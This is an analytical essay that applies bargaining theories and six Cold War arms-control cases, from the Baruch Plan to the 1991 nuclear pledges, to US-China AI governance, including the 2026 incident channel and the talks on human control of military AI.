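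Suppose a state gets its way in 80 per cent of disputes while it is dominant and in 40 per cent after its lead fades. If it binds itself now, it gets its way in 60 per cent throughout. Let f be the share of the future that comes after its lead has gone, weighted by how much the leader cares about each period. Binding itself is better when

60 > 80(1 − f) + 40f,

which means when f is more than a half. On these illustrative numbers, a leader that expects to stay in front, or thinks mainly about the next few years, will prefer to remain free.

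Weaker states also have to believe that the leader will stay bound. Ikenberry thinks democracies can convince them more easily, because outsiders can watch how democratic governments make decisions and can lobby them. He argues that although a dominant state can leave an institution, leaving becomes harder over time, as other states and the leader's own officials build their plans around the institution.

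*Hegemonic stability theory* puts much less weight on institutions. It grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so severe because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. No country took on the necessary role of lending in the crisis and continuing to buy other countries' goods. According to the theory, international rules last while one dominant state is able and willing to bear the burden of maintaining them, and decay when it no longer is, whatever agreements it has signed.

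Duncan Snidal challenged this in a 1985 article, "The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory", arguing that a leader's decline can make cooperation more likely. Suppose an arrangement costs 10 to run and produces benefits worth 20. A state that receives 60 per cent of the benefits gets 12, so it will pay the whole cost alone. If its share falls to 40 per cent, it gets only 8 and stops paying. But if a second state now receives 35 per cent, the two together get 15, and both gain if each pays 5. The second state, which could previously let the leader pay for everything, now has a reason to contribute. Snidal also doubted that a dominant state's order is good for everyone, since a state strong enough to provide order can usually make others pay for it.

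Ikenberry would advise a leader to bind itself early, while it has the most to offer. Hegemonic stability theory implies that when the leader commits matters less than whether it will keep supporting the institutions. Snidal's argument implies that agreement may be easier once rivals have nearly caught up. None of these arguments is mainly about weapons, so arms control is a rough test of them. Its advantage is that the parties were rivals, as the United States and China are, rather than allies.

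| Case | Who led | What a state did alone | What the states agreed | How they checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, the only nuclear power | Nothing | Nothing | Proposed international ownership and inspection | Never began |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States, in warheads | Soviet halt, later a conditional US and British one | Nothing in writing | Each side's own detectors | 34 months |
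| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | United States, in warheads | US halt | A treaty | Each side's own detectors | Still in force |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Probably the United States | US renunciation and destruction of stocks | A convention | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Soviet Union, in this class of missile | Neither side gave up its missiles first | A treaty | Inspectors on site | 31 years |
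| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | United States overall | US withdrawal, then a Soviet one | Matching public pledges | No inspections | Mostly kept, though Washington disputes Russia's record |

### An offer made from a monopoly

In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that countries surrender the technology to an international body, which would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations in June, adding that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules.

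The difficulty was the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the new system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to accept inspection and give up its own programme before then. The Soviet counterproposal put a ban and the destruction of all bombs first, and controls later. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan, and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

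This case partly supports Ikenberry's argument. The United States saw that its monopoly would fade and tried to trade it for a lasting order when its advantage was greatest. But it offered only a promise to bind itself later, and it tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who apply the episode to AI mostly treat it as a warning, partly because the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. Some still value it for widening the range of ideas that governments were willing to discuss.

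An offer with its steps in a better order might also have failed, because Stalin already had a crash programme to build the bomb and may have been unwilling to accept inspectors on any terms. The case shows only that an offer from a monopolist isn't enough by itself. This matters for Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that America share the benefits of superintelligence once it has clearly won, because he too would have the rival accept limits while the leader kept its advantage.

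### A halt that collapsed and one that lasted

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain kept testing that summer. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too, while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three stopped.

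The pause in nuclear testing had no signed agreement behind it. A conference of experts had designed a monitoring network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, but the governments never built it. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet leaders complained that a Western ally was testing while they held back. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

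The Soviet government had prepared to test while its rivals assumed that the halt in testing would continue. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. A long lag creates the same danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. American officials became wary of any halt they could not inspect.

President Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963 with a narrower promise. He announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July and finished in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August, and it took effect in October.

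The main change was the treaty's scope. It left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space from outside the other side's territory. They could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides had failed to agree on how many inspections this required. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow would allow two or three. Both sides had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping.

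This made the treaty durable but limited what it achieved. The United States then carried out roughly 700 underground tests before stopping in 1992. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. Developers who limit only what outsiders can easily see, such as the date of a public release, could get a similar result.

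### Promises with and without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also saw an advantage in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. The United States was giving up something it did not much want, which helps explain why it acted alone.

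Other governments did follow, at least formally. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of these weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and other medical products and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues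 had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The United States did restrain itself, but this failed to reassure the Soviet Union, the rival it most needed to reassure. Nixon's decision still looks fairly sound, since he thought the United States was safer without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. It would have been unwise if he had given up something vital in the hope of a Soviet response. Germ weapons are also the closest of these cases to AI in one respect, because a laboratory making vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one making weapons, just as a data centre serving customers resembles one training a model.

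The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about differently. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of western Europe. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel a planned American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. It refused, the American missiles began to arrive in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The two sides agreed only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Those who favour pressing ahead can fairly cite this as a case where a deployment gave a government something to trade. But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and nobody can say how much the missiles contributed.

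The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited declared sites, watched the destruction, and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country around the clock. Their inspection rights expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 it left the treaty. The Trump administration also complained that China, which had never joined, could build these missiles without limit.

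Inspection on this scale has been unusual outside nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other areas of arms control since the Second World War. One covers chemical weapons, and the other, on conventional forces in Europe, is now defunct.

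In September 1991 the United States returned to acting alone. A failed coup had shaken the Soviet Union the month before, and President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the country broke up. A treaty would have taken years. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked Gorbachev to do something similar, and eight days later Gorbachev responded with comparable cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

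Together these pledges removed thousands of warheads from service without a treaty or inspections. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to complete its part, and without agreed inspections there is no accepted way to settle the dispute. But the exchange achieved its immediate purpose faster than any negotiation could have.

The evidence for these theories is mixed. Bush acted when American power was close to its peak, as Ikenberry would recommend, and he could safely continue even without a reply, which fits hegemonic stability theory. Neither theory explains the treaties of 1963 and 1987 very well. By then the Soviet Union could do the United States terrible damage, so each side had something to gain from the other's restraint, which is closer to Snidal's account. The end of the 1987 treaty also counts a little against Ikenberry, because the United States left after three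 decades in which leaving should have become harder.

### Osgood's graduated steps

Bush's approach resembled a strategy that the psychologist Charles Osgood set out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Osgood thought two hostile powers could become trapped because each interpreted the other's offers as tricks. His remedy was *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, or GRIT, in which one side takes a series of small conciliatory steps and adjusts them in light of the other side's response.

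The side taking a step must announce it in advance as part of a general policy and invite the other side to reciprocate, without insisting on a particular concession. It must then carry out the step on schedule, even if it has received no answer. The other side must be able to see for itself that the step has happened, and no step may weaken the first side's ability to defend itself or retaliate. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be somewhat larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds firmly enough to undo the gain and then tries again.

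The design limits how much a leader can lose. A state nine months ahead could pause for two weeks at a time and give up after three unanswered pauses, having lost at most six weeks. A company level with its rival may fall behind during the first pause.

Kennedy's 1963 initiative is the best fit. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), traced a series of exchanges that began with the June speech. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Nikita Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop making strategic bombers. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and later that year the United States approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months before the speech and both wanted to avoid a repeat,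 so they might have reached agreement without the preliminary gestures.

The 1991 cuts fit most of Osgood's conditions, though Bush began with a very large step and provided no inspection. The 1958 moratorium fits less well. It began with reciprocal halts, but the American halt was conditional from the start, and neither side could confirm that the other was not preparing to resume. Nixon acted alone and invited others to join a convention, but he gave Moscow little way to confirm that the American biological weapons programme had ended. The 1987 treaty came from hard bargaining over what each side would give up. Baruch asked for trust before the United States had taken any step.

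Osgood's strategy addresses how rivals who expect a race could come to expect restraint, a problem the race models leave open. Psychologists testing versions of it in laboratory games have often found that announced conciliatory moves increase cooperation. But students playing for small sums have much less to fear from a mistake than governments do.

### The talks between the United States and China

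China and the United States have discussed AI intermittently since 2023, and the talks began badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese "naturally" saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Soviet officials reacted similarly to the Baruch Plan.

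The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. Alarm over Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 changed that, and in September President Xi visited Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. Under the seventh item, the two governments would hold an AI dialogue, meeting next in November, and establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

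Neither side promised any restraint. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is the reasoning of a leader whose f is close to zero, since a leader whose lead will last has no reason to trade it for anything. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had put the lead at three to six months, and on that estimate Ikenberry's argument for making an offer soon is much stronger.

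Ikenberry's bargain also needs a follower that expects to stay behind for a while. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If each government expects to lead later, neither gains by accepting limits now. McGuire thought the September results might already be near the most that US-China relations would allow.

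The incident channel still needs much work. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

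In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two countries share practices for testing advanced models before release. But the administration tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, two days before the president landed in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

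Chinese and American accounts differ on what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen. China's account, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), records Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and ensure that it is "always under human control". On television the next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said the agreement covered only a "major military operation". His first description would cover a single drone strike, but his second might not.

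No text exists to settle the difference. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In this respect it is weaker than what the two countries did in November 2024. President Biden and Xi then affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That affirmation was a single sentence and included no means of checking compliance.

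The arrangement also depends heavily on President Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times reported that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would stay out of trouble while both men remained in power. Trump has about two years left in office. The 1958 moratorium also rested on leaders' declarations, and it ended within eight months of Kennedy succeeding Eisenhower.

The 1963 hotline may be a fairer comparison. It restrained neither side, but it was one of several steps that led to a treaty within weeks. The incident channel could play a similar part if one government used it well. For example, even before the two countries had agreed on a threshold for warnings, the United States could warn China that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network. China could check the warning against its own records, and the United States would reveal little about its models. That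 would meet most of Osgood's conditions, although it would not slow AI development.

### How far the cases carry over

People have studied these six famous cases because they turned out dramatically well or badly, and anyone choosing them already knows how they ended. Many small acts of restraint that a rival ignored have probably left little trace, so the list can't show how often going first works. The Soviet Union was one of the two main parties in all six cases, and China may respond differently.

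Nuclear weapons make no profit for the country that owns them. Kennedy gave up no revenue or customers when he stopped nuclear testing, and neither did Nixon when he closed a weapons program. An AI developer gives up more by holding back, because continued development brings in revenue and speeds up research every month. Its restraint is also harder to observe than a missile or an explosion, even if monitoring of chips improves. A company can restart a paused training run in a day, while a state that destroyed its missiles needed years to rebuild them.

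Companies differ from states in other ways too. A company that falls behind for a few months may lose its investors and staff, while a state would still exist. Companies can't sign treaties, and similar agreements between them may break competition law. But a company has a government above it, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not. The US government could impose a limit on every American developer at once, and the Chinese government could do the same for Chinese developers. The cases are therefore more informative about a bargain between those two governments than about one between Anthropic and OpenAI.

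Timing may be the hardest part of these precedents to apply to AI. The missile treaty took six years from Reagan's first offer to the signing, about twelve times as long as a six-month American lead in AI. Only the exchanges of 1963 and 1991 were quick enough to finish during such a lead. In both, a president announced a step that his own government could carry out immediately, and the other side answered within days.
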